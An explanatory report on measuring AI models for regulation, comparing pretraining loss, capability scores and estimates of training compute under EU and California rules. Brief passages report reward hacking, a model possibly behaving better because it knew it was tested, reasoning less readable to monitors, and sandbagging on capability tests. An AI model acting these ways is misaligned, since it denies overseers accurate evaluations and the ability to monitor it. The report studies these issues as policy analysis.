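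Even an accurate loss curve can mislead, because nobody knows the lowest loss possible, or floor. Every text is partly unpredictable, for example where a programmer has chosen an arbitrary name, so no model can reach zero. Between GPT-6.2 Astra and the internal model, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.029. That removed 6 per cent of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.30, but 18 per cent if it is 0.60. Pachocki expects progress on loss to slow near the floor while each small improvement brings a larger increase in intelligence. Equal drops in loss therefore don't mean equal gains in capability, and a slowing curve would not necessarily be reassuring.

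### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and considers it a much better guide to capability than total training compute. The objection is to using it as a limit. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model, and the pretraining loss stays the same. 凤凰网 gives these losses and scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index:

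| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
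| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The three Sonnet models had the same loss to three decimal places, yet they gained more than 10 points. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. (Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so comparisons between the two companies are less reliable than those within one.)

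These examples come from a period when developers were starting to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. Loss tracks AECI much more closely among the seven Claude models from June to November 2026. A linear fit accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in AECI, which rises by 5.6 points for each 0.01 reduction in loss. This is weak evidence of a lasting relationship, because there are only seven models and they all improved over time. But it suggests that loss can rank models fairly well when their post-training is similar.

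The same line fits older models badly. At a loss of 0.279 it predicts an AECI of about 155, 15 points too high for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 25 too high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A regulator that used the line to choose a loss limit would have to keep revising the limit as post-training changed. According to 凤凰网, METR also found that the ECI did not speed up nearly as much in 2026 as OpenAI's loss did.

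Pachocki and Kaplan agree that capability can increase without a reduction in pretraining loss. Pachocki lists advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of perplexity, and notes that one of them, step-by-step reasoning, increases capability greatly. The proposed limits would also use "other measurements". Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but they don't rule out loss as one part of a wider test.

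### How a developer could get round a limit

A company that wants to look good will try to report a low loss, but one that wants to stay within a limit has a reason to prefer a high loss. Kaplan argues that developers could raise the measured loss without making the finished product worse. Adjustments to the model normally get smaller towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A developer could skip part of this step and make up for it in later training. It could also train the model partly on a goal other than next-token prediction, or format its training data differently from the test data.

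A developer may let pretraining loss rise without intending to cheat, because customers don't pay for a low loss and a higher one does the developer little harm. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan argues that making a model look weaker on the ECI is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results, and an auditor would be more likely to notice.

That argument works best for the version a company sells. A developer could still test an internal model with poor prompts or few tools, which would make its capability score too low. Auditors could also counter some of the tricks that distort loss, for example by completing the last stage of pretraining and giving the model a little practice on the test's format. They would need to know the developer's methods in detail and have access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to hosting outside evaluators,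 which would make such checks more practical.

### Would a limit make training more dangerous?

Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss would lead developers to combine smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not apply. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, each with tasks and a way of scoring them. If an environment's scoring is faulty, a model can learn to get high scores without doing what its developers intended.

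As evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. IT之家 lists their scores on an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, as 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with larger pretrained bases behaved better. Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

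Even without that complication, the comparison would not settle the question. A loss limit would make developers choose between a strong base model with moderate reinforcement learning and a weaker one with much more. To learn which is safer, researchers would need to build both kinds at the same level of capability. Kaplan's four models differ in capability, and the scores don't separate the effect of the base model from the effect of later training.

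Stronger pretraining also has risks. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. 凤凰网 notes that OpenAI also reported somewhat less readable reasoning from GPT-6 Astra, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. Kaplan accepts these findings but expects monitoring models to improve as well. Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well as loss falls further.

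Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add post-training capability scores, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki would also combine loss with other evidence, so their proposals are closer than the exchange might suggest. They differ mainly on whether a developer that reaches the agreed loss should have to stop before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

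## How accurate have the compute estimates been?

In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that outsiders had typically overestimated its training compute. Analysts can rarely check their estimates against a developer's own figures. When they can, the developer has usually given only an upper limit or a rough cost, which may show that an estimate was too high but not by how much.

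### What the confidence grades mean

Each of Epoch AI's confidence grades stands for a 90 per cent interval, so if the grades are accurate, about one true value in ten will fall outside its interval.

"Confident" covers figures that the developer published or that analysts calculated with little guesswork. "Likely" applies when analysts are unsure of the utilisation and something else, such as the number format. "Speculative" applies when analysts have only plausible ranges for the main inputs, such as the chips and the length of the run.

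Suppose the central estimate for a model is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of California's threshold. The last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

| Grade | Error allowed either way | 90% interval (FLOP) | Chance that the model used more than 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× | 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 | 15% |
| Likely | 10× | 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 | 31% |
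| Speculative | 31× | 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27 | 37% |

A model estimated at half the threshold still has about a one-in-seven chance of being over it, even if the estimate is graded Confident. For 95 per cent confidence that a model is under 10^26 FLOP, its central estimate must be below 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP if graded Confident, 10^25 if graded Likely and 3.2 × 10^24 if graded Speculative.

Epoch AI's grades are fairly coarse because a single grade covers a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, and reflects the least certain of the three. A model whose developer published its compute can therefore get a low grade because its dataset size is unknown.

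As with GPT-4, the range a grade allows can be much wider than the range the analysts worked out. Epoch AI's notes on Claude Opus 4, a large Anthropic model from 2025, give a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but the Speculative grade on Epoch's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 allows values from about 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^27.

### Checking the estimates for Claude

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the 10^26 FLOP class. In early 2025, Anthropic told him that the model did not belong in that class and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Mollick added a note to his article with this correction, which Willison (2025) reproduces.

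The model's training compute can be roughly estimated from its cost. At $2 an hour for an H100 and 40 per cent utilisation, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $50 million, training took between 1.4 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a figure of 10^26 was roughly three to seven times too high. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 × 10^25 is within that range, but this doesn't show that it is accurate, because Epoch AI based it on Anthropic's comments about the cost.

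Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, is a better test. Epoch AI estimated from its benchmark scores that it took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. On the same assumptions, the compute Epoch AI estimated would have cost about $51 million. The estimate was therefore about right, or at worst about two and a half times too high. Epoch AI lists Amodei's remark beside its estimate and may have used it as a check, so even this test isn't fully independent.

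The December 2026 statement covers many more models but is less specific. Kaplan made it in the article on pretraining loss, and Sam McCandlish repeated it on social media. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that some of the models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. The figure includes post-training, so outsiders can't explain the gap by assuming that Anthropic counted only pretraining.

Anthropic did not name the models or say how many it meant by "most". A small model such as Haiku 5.5 counts towards "most" just as much as Fable 5.2, the company's strongest model. Anthropic said that some of the models under 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier, but other models that advanced it may have used more compute than that.

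Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the size and cost of frontier models on the forum LessWrong, had estimated 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series. In a reply to backslashN's post about the disclosure, Nesov concluded that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably among the models under 10^26, and worked out which assumptions might have been wrong. Putting the old and new assumptions into 6ND gives:

| | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
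|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Revised estimate | 450 billion | 60 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The parameter count enters this calculation twice, because the number of tokens depends on it. Dividing the parameter count by 1.44 therefore halves the compute, and halving the tokens per parameter halves the compute again.

Nesov inferred the model's size partly from the cost of serving it, assuming that the chips reached 60 to 70 per cent of their potential. If they reached only about 40 per cent, a smaller model would have cost as much to serve. Nesov also assumed that Anthropic trained in an 8-bit format, but now thinks 16-bit is more likely. Assuming the wrong format may cause larger errors in future estimates, because Nvidia's new Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, while older chips run only twice as fast.

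Nesov's new figure is still an estimate. Anthropic's statement gives an upper limit, and Nesov chose assumptions to satisfy it. If Anthropic's "most" does not include the Opus 4 models, the earlier figure could still be right.

The statement doesn't test the highest estimates. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an article about Claude Mythos Preview, quotes a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP to train. Nesov thinks that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Claude Opus 4 falls outside the statement because Anthropic released it in 2025.

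Epoch AI's imputed figure for GPT-4.5 is the estimate most likely to have been too low, but the only evidence for this is another estimate, based on the data centre.

| Model | Public estimate (FLOP) | Later or better evidence | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 10^26 (Mollick, 2025) | Anthropic: below the 10^26 class, a few tens of millions of dollars | 3 to 7 times too high |
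| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 (Epoch AI) | Amodei: a few tens of millions of dollars | About right, or up to 2.5 times too high |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | 3 × 10^26 (Nesov) | Anthropic: most 2026 Claude models below 10^26 | At least 3 times too high, if the statement covers them |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 (Epoch AI) | Data-centre evidence: about 2.6 × 10^26 | About 4 times too low |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (Epoch AI) | None | Unknown |
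| Claude Mythos Preview | About 10^27 (Greenblatt, 2026) | None | Unknown |

All four likely errors are smaller than a factor of ten. The table has only six estimates, three of them from Epoch AI, which is too few to show whether nine in ten true values fall within Epoch AI's intervals.

### Random error and shared bias

Anthropic's description of the public estimates suggests that they tend to err in the same direction. Random error alone would make about half of them too high and half too low. Errors lean in one direction when many analysts rely on the same wrong assumption.

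Wide intervals can hide such a bias. Suppose it tripled every estimate graded Likely, on top of the random error the grade allows for. About 80 per cent of the true values would fall within their intervals, instead of 90 per cent, and a handful of disclosures would be too few to reveal the difference. The direction of the errors would be a better clue, since 78 per cent of the estimates would be too high.

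Benchmark imputation overestimates compute because it relies on the common assumption that developers still train models as they did a year or two ago. Analysts who expect each generation to use far more compute than the last can make a similar mistake. Anthropic may have encouraged that expectation in 2025 when it added, in its correction to Mollick, that future models would be "much bigger". But a model trained with two and a half times Epoch AI's compute figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would fit that description and still be under 10^26 FLOP.

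Analysts can also overestimate training compute by starting from all the chips a company has. Greenblatt's guess for Mythos started from Anthropic's total supply of computing power. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute goes to answering requests. If experiments take half of the rest, a training run gets 28 per cent of the company's chips. An analyst who assumed that the run used all of them would overestimate its compute by a factor of 3.6, and would make a similar error for every company that divides its compute in a similar way.

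Copying makes a single estimate look like several. AI Magicx and Miraflow, two websites about AI tools, attribute to "independent researchers" an estimate that Claude Mythos 5 has 800 billion to 1.2 trillion active parameters. Both sites use the same sentence and neither names a researcher, so they may be repeating one estimate, made by an unknown method. If the model was trained on 20 trillion tokens, the 6ND formula would give 9.6 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP for this range.

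Careful databases have a milder form of this problem, because some of their estimates depend on others. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of Epoch AI's data, lists 4.64 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok-3. That estimate is based partly on how long a cluster of 100,000 H100s spent on training and partly on xAI's statement that Grok 2 used more compute than GPT-4. Using that statement requires a figure for GPT-4's compute, and the table's figure, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is itself an estimate. An error in it can therefore carry over to the estimate for Grok-3.

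Another source of bias is that developers choose what to disclose. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identified 81 models with enough published detail to confirm that they were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and another 86 that might qualify but lacked confirmed details. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* warns that listing only confirmed models would leave out notable ones such as Claude 3. If the developers that publish are less efficient than those that don't, assumptions based on the first group will produce overestimates for the second.

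According to IT之家, Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their figures. If it is right, the public estimates for Claude were probably further off than those for other models. Dividing every company's estimate by four because that seems to work for Claude would therefore be a mistake.

Corrections are selective too. A developer has more reason to correct an estimate that wrongly puts its model above a legal threshold than one that wrongly puts it below, so overestimates may be more common among the known errors than among all errors. A company that likes to advertise the size of its training runs would have the opposite incentive, so the overall effect is uncertain.

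### Why averaging doesn't remove the bias

Each estimate can be written as a product:

estimate = true compute × shared bias × the source's own error

If the sources' own errors are independent, they partly cancel in an average. The shared bias is the same in every estimate, so it doesn't cancel. In the following invented example, a model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, every source overestimates by a factor of three, and each source's own error is typically a factor of two either way. For simplicity, the sources' own errors balance out exactly:

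| Number of sources | Average estimate (FLOP) | 90% interval, ignoring the shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 8.5 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 16 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 to 2.0 × 10^26 |

The averages are geometric, which suits errors that multiply. The interval barely includes the true value with one source and excludes it with four. With sixteen, the whole interval lies above the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the analyst would be confident that the model had passed it when the model had used only half that much compute.

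Sources can also share part of their error without the analyst knowing its direction, for instance because they all rely on the same news report. If half of the variance in their errors is common to all of them, sixteen sources are about as informative as two independent ones. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent sources is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of sources and r is the shared fraction of the variance. For sixteen sources it gives 16 ÷ 8.5, or about 1.9, and adding more sources would never raise the result above two.

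Comparing methods helps more when they have different weaknesses. For GPT-4.5, evidence from the data centre revealed a fourfold disagreement that more benchmark scores might never have shown. A reliable disclosure also helps, because it lets analysts correct an assumption wherever they have used it. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov also lowered an estimate for the large model that Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027, from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The statement affected both estimates because they shared assumptions.

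### What the errors do to trends

Estimates that are all off by the same factor still give the right growth rate for training compute. But if they are all too high, they make the field seem further along than it is. When compute grows fourfold a year, a threefold overestimate makes the first model above 10^26 FLOP seem to arrive nine or ten months too early.

The bias may well have grown, however, as developers disclosed less and their methods changed. Suppose estimates were right in 2023 and three times too high by 2026. If estimated compute grew fourfold a year, or 64-fold in total, the real increase was only about 21-fold, or 2.8-fold a year. In a series from 2010 to 2026, the same bias at the end would raise a true rate of 3.7-fold a year to an estimated 4-fold. Heim and Koessler's fourfold rate since 2010 is therefore less affected by recent overestimates than a trend that covers only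 the past few years.

Random errors can also distort trends, especially in counts of models above a threshold. Suppose 100 models took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and 20 took 2 × 10^26, and analysts estimated them all with the errors of a Likely grade. About 31 of the smaller models would appear above 10^26 FLOP, and only about 6 of the larger ones would appear below it, so the analysts would count 45 models above the threshold instead of 20. The count would be too high because many more models are below the threshold than above it, even though errors are equally likely in both directions.

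Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP. By extrapolation, Epoch AI expected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to suspect that the 2027 figure is too high, since most of this leading developer's models in 2026 were below the threshold. The 2030 projection could be wrong even if the compute estimates were perfect. 凤凰网 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP.

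Charts of the largest model to date have a related problem, because a model can appear to be the largest only because its compute was overestimated. If ten models were each trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and analysts estimated their compute with the accuracy of a Confident grade, the highest estimate would typically be about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

Overestimating the compute of recent models also makes algorithmic progress look slower than it was. Suppose a developer's models improve in one year by as much as a 24-fold increase in compute would have achieved with the old methods. If outsiders think the developer used four times as much compute as the year before, they will conclude its methods became six times as efficient. But if their estimate for the newer model is three times the true figure, compute grew by only a third and the methods became 18 times as efficient.

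## What should a law or a forecast do when its preferred measurement is missing?

A regulator may have to decide whether a law covers a model when nobody outside the company knows its training compute. An analyst can give a range, but the regulator must answer yes or no. The organizer of a forecasting contest has the same problem when marking predictions right or wrong. The regulator and the organizer can each specify in advance what to use instead if the developer publishes nothing, or leave the decision to experts when the case arises.

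### A fixed method or expert judgement?

A fixed method makes figures easier to compare. If a rule assumes that every training run reaches 40 per cent of its chips' peak speed, two runs with the same chips and length get the same figure, whoever does the calculation. Some figures will be wrong. For a run that reached only 20 per cent, the figure will be twice the true compute. An expert who knew about that run's problems could correct the figure, but another expert might not know about them, and readers then couldn't tell whether a difference between two models' figures came from the models or from the people assessing them.

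Experts can use new evidence sooner than a fixed formula allows. Nesov, for example, revised the assumptions behind an earlier estimate after Anthropic's disclosure, while someone bound by a formula would have had to keep the old assumptions until its next revision. But experts often share assumptions, and they may know which answer would suit their employer or their own past predictions and be tempted to give it. Adopting a fixed method removes that temptation, although people can still choose the method for the results they expect from it.

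A company can also plan its training around a published formula. If the formula counts only the chips at one site, for example, the company can split the run across several sites. It can't plan as precisely around a panel's judgement, but it can lobby the panel.

A reasonable compromise is to fix the method for a set period and let experts revise it between periods, before they see the figures for new models. They should then recalculate the old figures with the revised method and publish both versions. Otherwise a change of method could look like a change in the models.

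### Epoch AI's practice as a fallback order

Epoch AI's staff work through four methods in order: the developer's own figure, a count of operations, a hardware estimate and benchmark scores. This order is a good starting point for a rule, but the rule would also have to define when a method's inputs count as missing.

The first two methods can't be used for GPT-4.5, for example, because OpenAI has published neither a compute figure nor the model's size. Following the order strictly would then mean using the hardware estimate of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts the model above California's threshold. But Epoch AI's list gives a benchmark-based estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The geometric mean of the two is 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither method supports that figure.

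A rule could accept a hardware estimate only if separate evidence supports the number of chips and the length of the run, leaving utilisation as the only assumption. The estimate for GPT-4.5 would qualify, but one that started from all the chips a company owns would not.

A higher-ranked method is not always more accurate. Anthropic's rough cost figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from the developer, but it is vaguer than a careful count of operations would be. A count of operations can be worse than a hardware estimate if the analyst has guessed both the model's size and the amount of text, as in the GPT-4.1 estimate, which has a 21-fold range. The rule could therefore skip any method whose 90 per cent range is wider than, say, a factor of three either way, and return to the skipped methods only if no method meets that limit.

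### How the EU asks providers to estimate

A provider has its own records, so its difficulty is mostly timing. The European Commission expects it to estimate total training compute before the large pretraining run begins, by which time it has planned the run and reserved the chips. The provider may estimate from its hardware, count operations or use another method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent and documents its assumptions.

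If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and explains the method, including any approximations. A provider with a lower estimate should keep monitoring the total, because later training of the same model could take it over the threshold.

The 30 per cent margin gives providers some room to choose which estimate to report. A provider that reports 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP may have used anything from about 6.0 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25. The guidelines compare the estimate itself with the 10^25 threshold, so this provider would not have to notify. To be sure that its actual compute was below the threshold, it would need an estimate of about 7.7 × 10^24 or less. A provider whose two methods gave 9.5 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 would have a reason to report the first, because it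 would then avoid having to notify.

Passing the threshold creates a presumption that the provider can contest by arguing, from actual or forecast benchmark results, that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Arguing that safety measures have made the model harmless doesn't help, because the Commission treats those measures as part of managing the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities. It can fine a provider that failed to notify it.

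Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that compute, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk.

Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model that originally took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the company knows the original figure, its limit is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and it is well below that. If it doesn't know the figure, it is held to a lower substitute limit, which it exceeds. This strict fallback gives the company a good reason to ask the original developer for the figure, but doesn't give the developer a reason to provide it.

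Erben and colleagues looked at when a provider can be confident about its total training compute. Three to twelve months before training, it knows roughly how many chips it will have, but the design may still change. In the last days or weeks, it has usually fixed the design and committed the chips. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notification at about that point and a fuller one after training. A figure reported only after training would be more accurate, but the regulator would lose the chance to prepare.

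### Checking what a provider reports

A provider can aim to estimate its training compute to within 30 per cent, while even the best of Epoch AI's grades allows errors of up to a factor of three. A regulator's estimates fall somewhere in between, since it can demand records but can't be sure they are truthful or complete.

For declared runs, Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold between the hardware estimate and the count of operations as evidence that the provider had broken the rules. That threshold is very lenient, because if two estimates are both within the Commission's 30 per cent margin, one can be at most 1.86 times the other (1.3 ÷ 0.7). A regulator could reasonably ask for an explanation of any mismatch greater than twofold.

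Regulators can also check declared compute against electricity use, because providers must document the energy a model consumed. In an invented example, a provider declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP and reports that its computing equipment used 30 gigawatt-hours. An H100 and its share of the other equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so 30 gigawatt-hours would run H100s for 20.7 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform 2.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the declared amount. The provider might have an innocent explanation, such as older chips or long experiments on the same machines, but a regulator using the tenfold test would never ask for it.

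All of these figures come from the provider, so a careful provider could falsify them consistently. Cloud companies could supply independent evidence, since they already record their customers' use of chips for billing. But a developer could split its run between several cloud companies, and some developers own their data centres. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would also need help from other governments.

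Undeclared runs are harder to find. Erben and colleagues discuss making cloud companies identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and keeping a register of large clusters. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s, or roughly 100,000 H100s. A cluster a tenth of that size, running at 40 per cent of its peak, could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. A register with the US cut-off would therefore miss many clusters capable of training models that fall under the EU rules.

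A regulator could also look for models that score unusually well for their declared compute. This would help it choose which companies to question, but a high score wouldn't prove that a company lied, because better methods also raise scores. An honest developer with very efficient methods would attract the most suspicion. Protected channels for employees who report violations might be more useful, since a large training run is hard to hide from the people who work on it. Tamper-resistant logging on the chips would give much stronger evidence, but Erben and colleagues note that the technology isn't ready.

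A California state report of November 2026 proposes that licensed independent organisations continuously assess the large developers and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. If those organisations could see training records, the state would rarely need a fallback. The proposal needs new legislation to take effect.

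### 10^25 or 10^26?

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's. Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic has since recommended that American lawmakers lower their threshold to 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a regulator can examine only a limited number. They projected that between 25 and 2,007 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026. Many of these would be older designs that probably pose no systemic risk. At the growth rates they assumed, the threshold would have to double about every six months to keep covering only the most advanced models.

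Anthropic argues that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家 reports that McCandlish also said the 10^26 threshold left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible as a safety measure than one that would mainly burden rivals.

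The two recommendations differ partly because a threshold can serve two purposes. If lawmakers want to cover every model above a certain capability, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP a year later. If lawmakers want to cover only the leading models, the threshold should rise as long as the leaders keep using more compute. Anthropic's disclosure is a problem for the second approach, because at least one leading developer can stay at the frontier without very large runs.

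David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower figure. He says that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, and that the costs would help rich laboratories compete against smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He had earlier warned that a bill drafted by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

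Sacks's comparison with 10^27 looks weaker since Anthropic's disclosure four days later. Most of the 2026 Claude models used more than 10^25 FLOP, but less than ten times as much. The concern about small companies is more serious. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $14 million in rented H100s. If the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.35 a year, an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite, the same run would cost under $6 million three years later. Lawmakers could exempt companies below a certain size, and Anthropic's recommendation is limited to large developers.

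Some critics object to any compute threshold. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that small models increasingly outperform larger ones, that the chosen numbers have no clear scientific basis, and that fixed thresholds soon become outdated. In response, Erben and colleagues agree that regulators should justify and update the numbers. For small but capable models, they rely on the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold.

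That answer works in the EU, but SB 53 defines frontier models by compute alone. This strengthens the case for a lower fixed threshold in the US, because no other criterion determines which models are covered. California also needs some measure of capability to cover a strong model that took less compute than the threshold.

### Capability scores instead of compute, or as well

Kaplan would include the ECI or something like it among several measures. One option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would require companies to devote at least 70 per cent of their compute to serving customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research that they publish. The government would raise or lower those minimums according to capability scores, which could come from the ECI plus some private benchmarks. Auditors would also test internal models.

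A capability threshold would cover efficient models trained with little compute, but scores aren't available before training and may be hard to get before release. Epoch AI also revises the ECI, as it did in November 2026, and a revision could change which models a legal limit of 150 points covers. Lawmakers could instead cover any model that scores above a reference model, such as o3, when both scores come from the same version of the index. They would need to keep o3 available for new tests, or keep enough old results to compare it with newer models.

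Companies might also deliberately make their models perform badly on tests, which is called sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by briefly training the model on the tested tasks and by checking whether the company's research included training it to underperform. These checks require far more access than running a benchmark through an API.

How a law combines compute and capability thresholds affects how easily companies can avoid it. If the law covers only models that exceed both thresholds, a company can escape it by getting below either one. If exceeding either threshold is enough, the company has to get below both. The second version would cover more harmless models, so it would need a quick way to exempt them, like the EU's procedure for contesting the presumption.

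The AI Futures Project also suggests a rule that needs no capability score. Companies could use a model for AI research only if its training had finished at least nine months earlier. A date is easier to check than a score, although auditors would still have to decide which uses counted as AI research. The capability gap between the newest models and those allowed for research could also vary widely, depending on how much models had improved in those nine months.

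If the threshold followed the largest known run, companies could manipulate it in other ways. Suppose it were set at a tenth of that run. A company that announced a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP could raise the threshold from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 and exempt several of its own smaller models. It could also keep its largest run secret, which would hold the threshold down and burden smaller rivals. Fixed review dates would remove some of the uncertainty about the threshold, but companies could then time their training runs around the reviews. Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert body that can act at any time, and accept that this makes planning harder for developers.

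### Forecasts that depend on a database

Forecasters usually rely on someone else's records to settle a question. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) shows how much can depend on how those records are kept. Epoch AI first projected the compute of the largest future run from investment, hardware prices and training time. It then assumed that other models would be spread below the largest in roughly the historical pattern. It forecast about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 in its middle scenario, and about 10 and 80 in the other two.

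The count covers only models that Epoch AI considers notable, for example because they set a record or have many users. When Epoch AI made the forecast, it knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable. It also counts models built on the same pretraining run as one model. A rule that counted GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 as separate products would produce a much higher count.

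Epoch AI had training compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023, or 63 per cent. It extrapolated the two counts separately, projecting 155 notable base models in 2030 and 140 with compute figures, and concluded that the missing figures made little difference. But these projections imply that the share with figures will rise to 90 per cent, even though leading developers have been publishing less. If the share stayed at 63 per cent, only about 97 of the 155 models would have figures, and a count of models above any compute threshold would miss many that exceeded it.

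Models that enter the database late add to the uncertainty. The number of models recorded per year has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI's aggressive scenario assumes that this is only because of late entries, and projects 310 new models in 2030. The conservative scenario fits a straight line to the recorded numbers and projects 68. Someone who settled a forecast question too early would count too few models, but waiting doesn't guarantee that the missing ones will be added.

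On 24 March 2025, Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff how many models would be near the largest training run in 2027, requesting a median and a 10th to 90th percentile range. The question's definitions act as resolution rules. To count, a model must be notable, involve a new training run, and have more than 10 per cent of the largest run's compute. Post-trained versions don't count separately.

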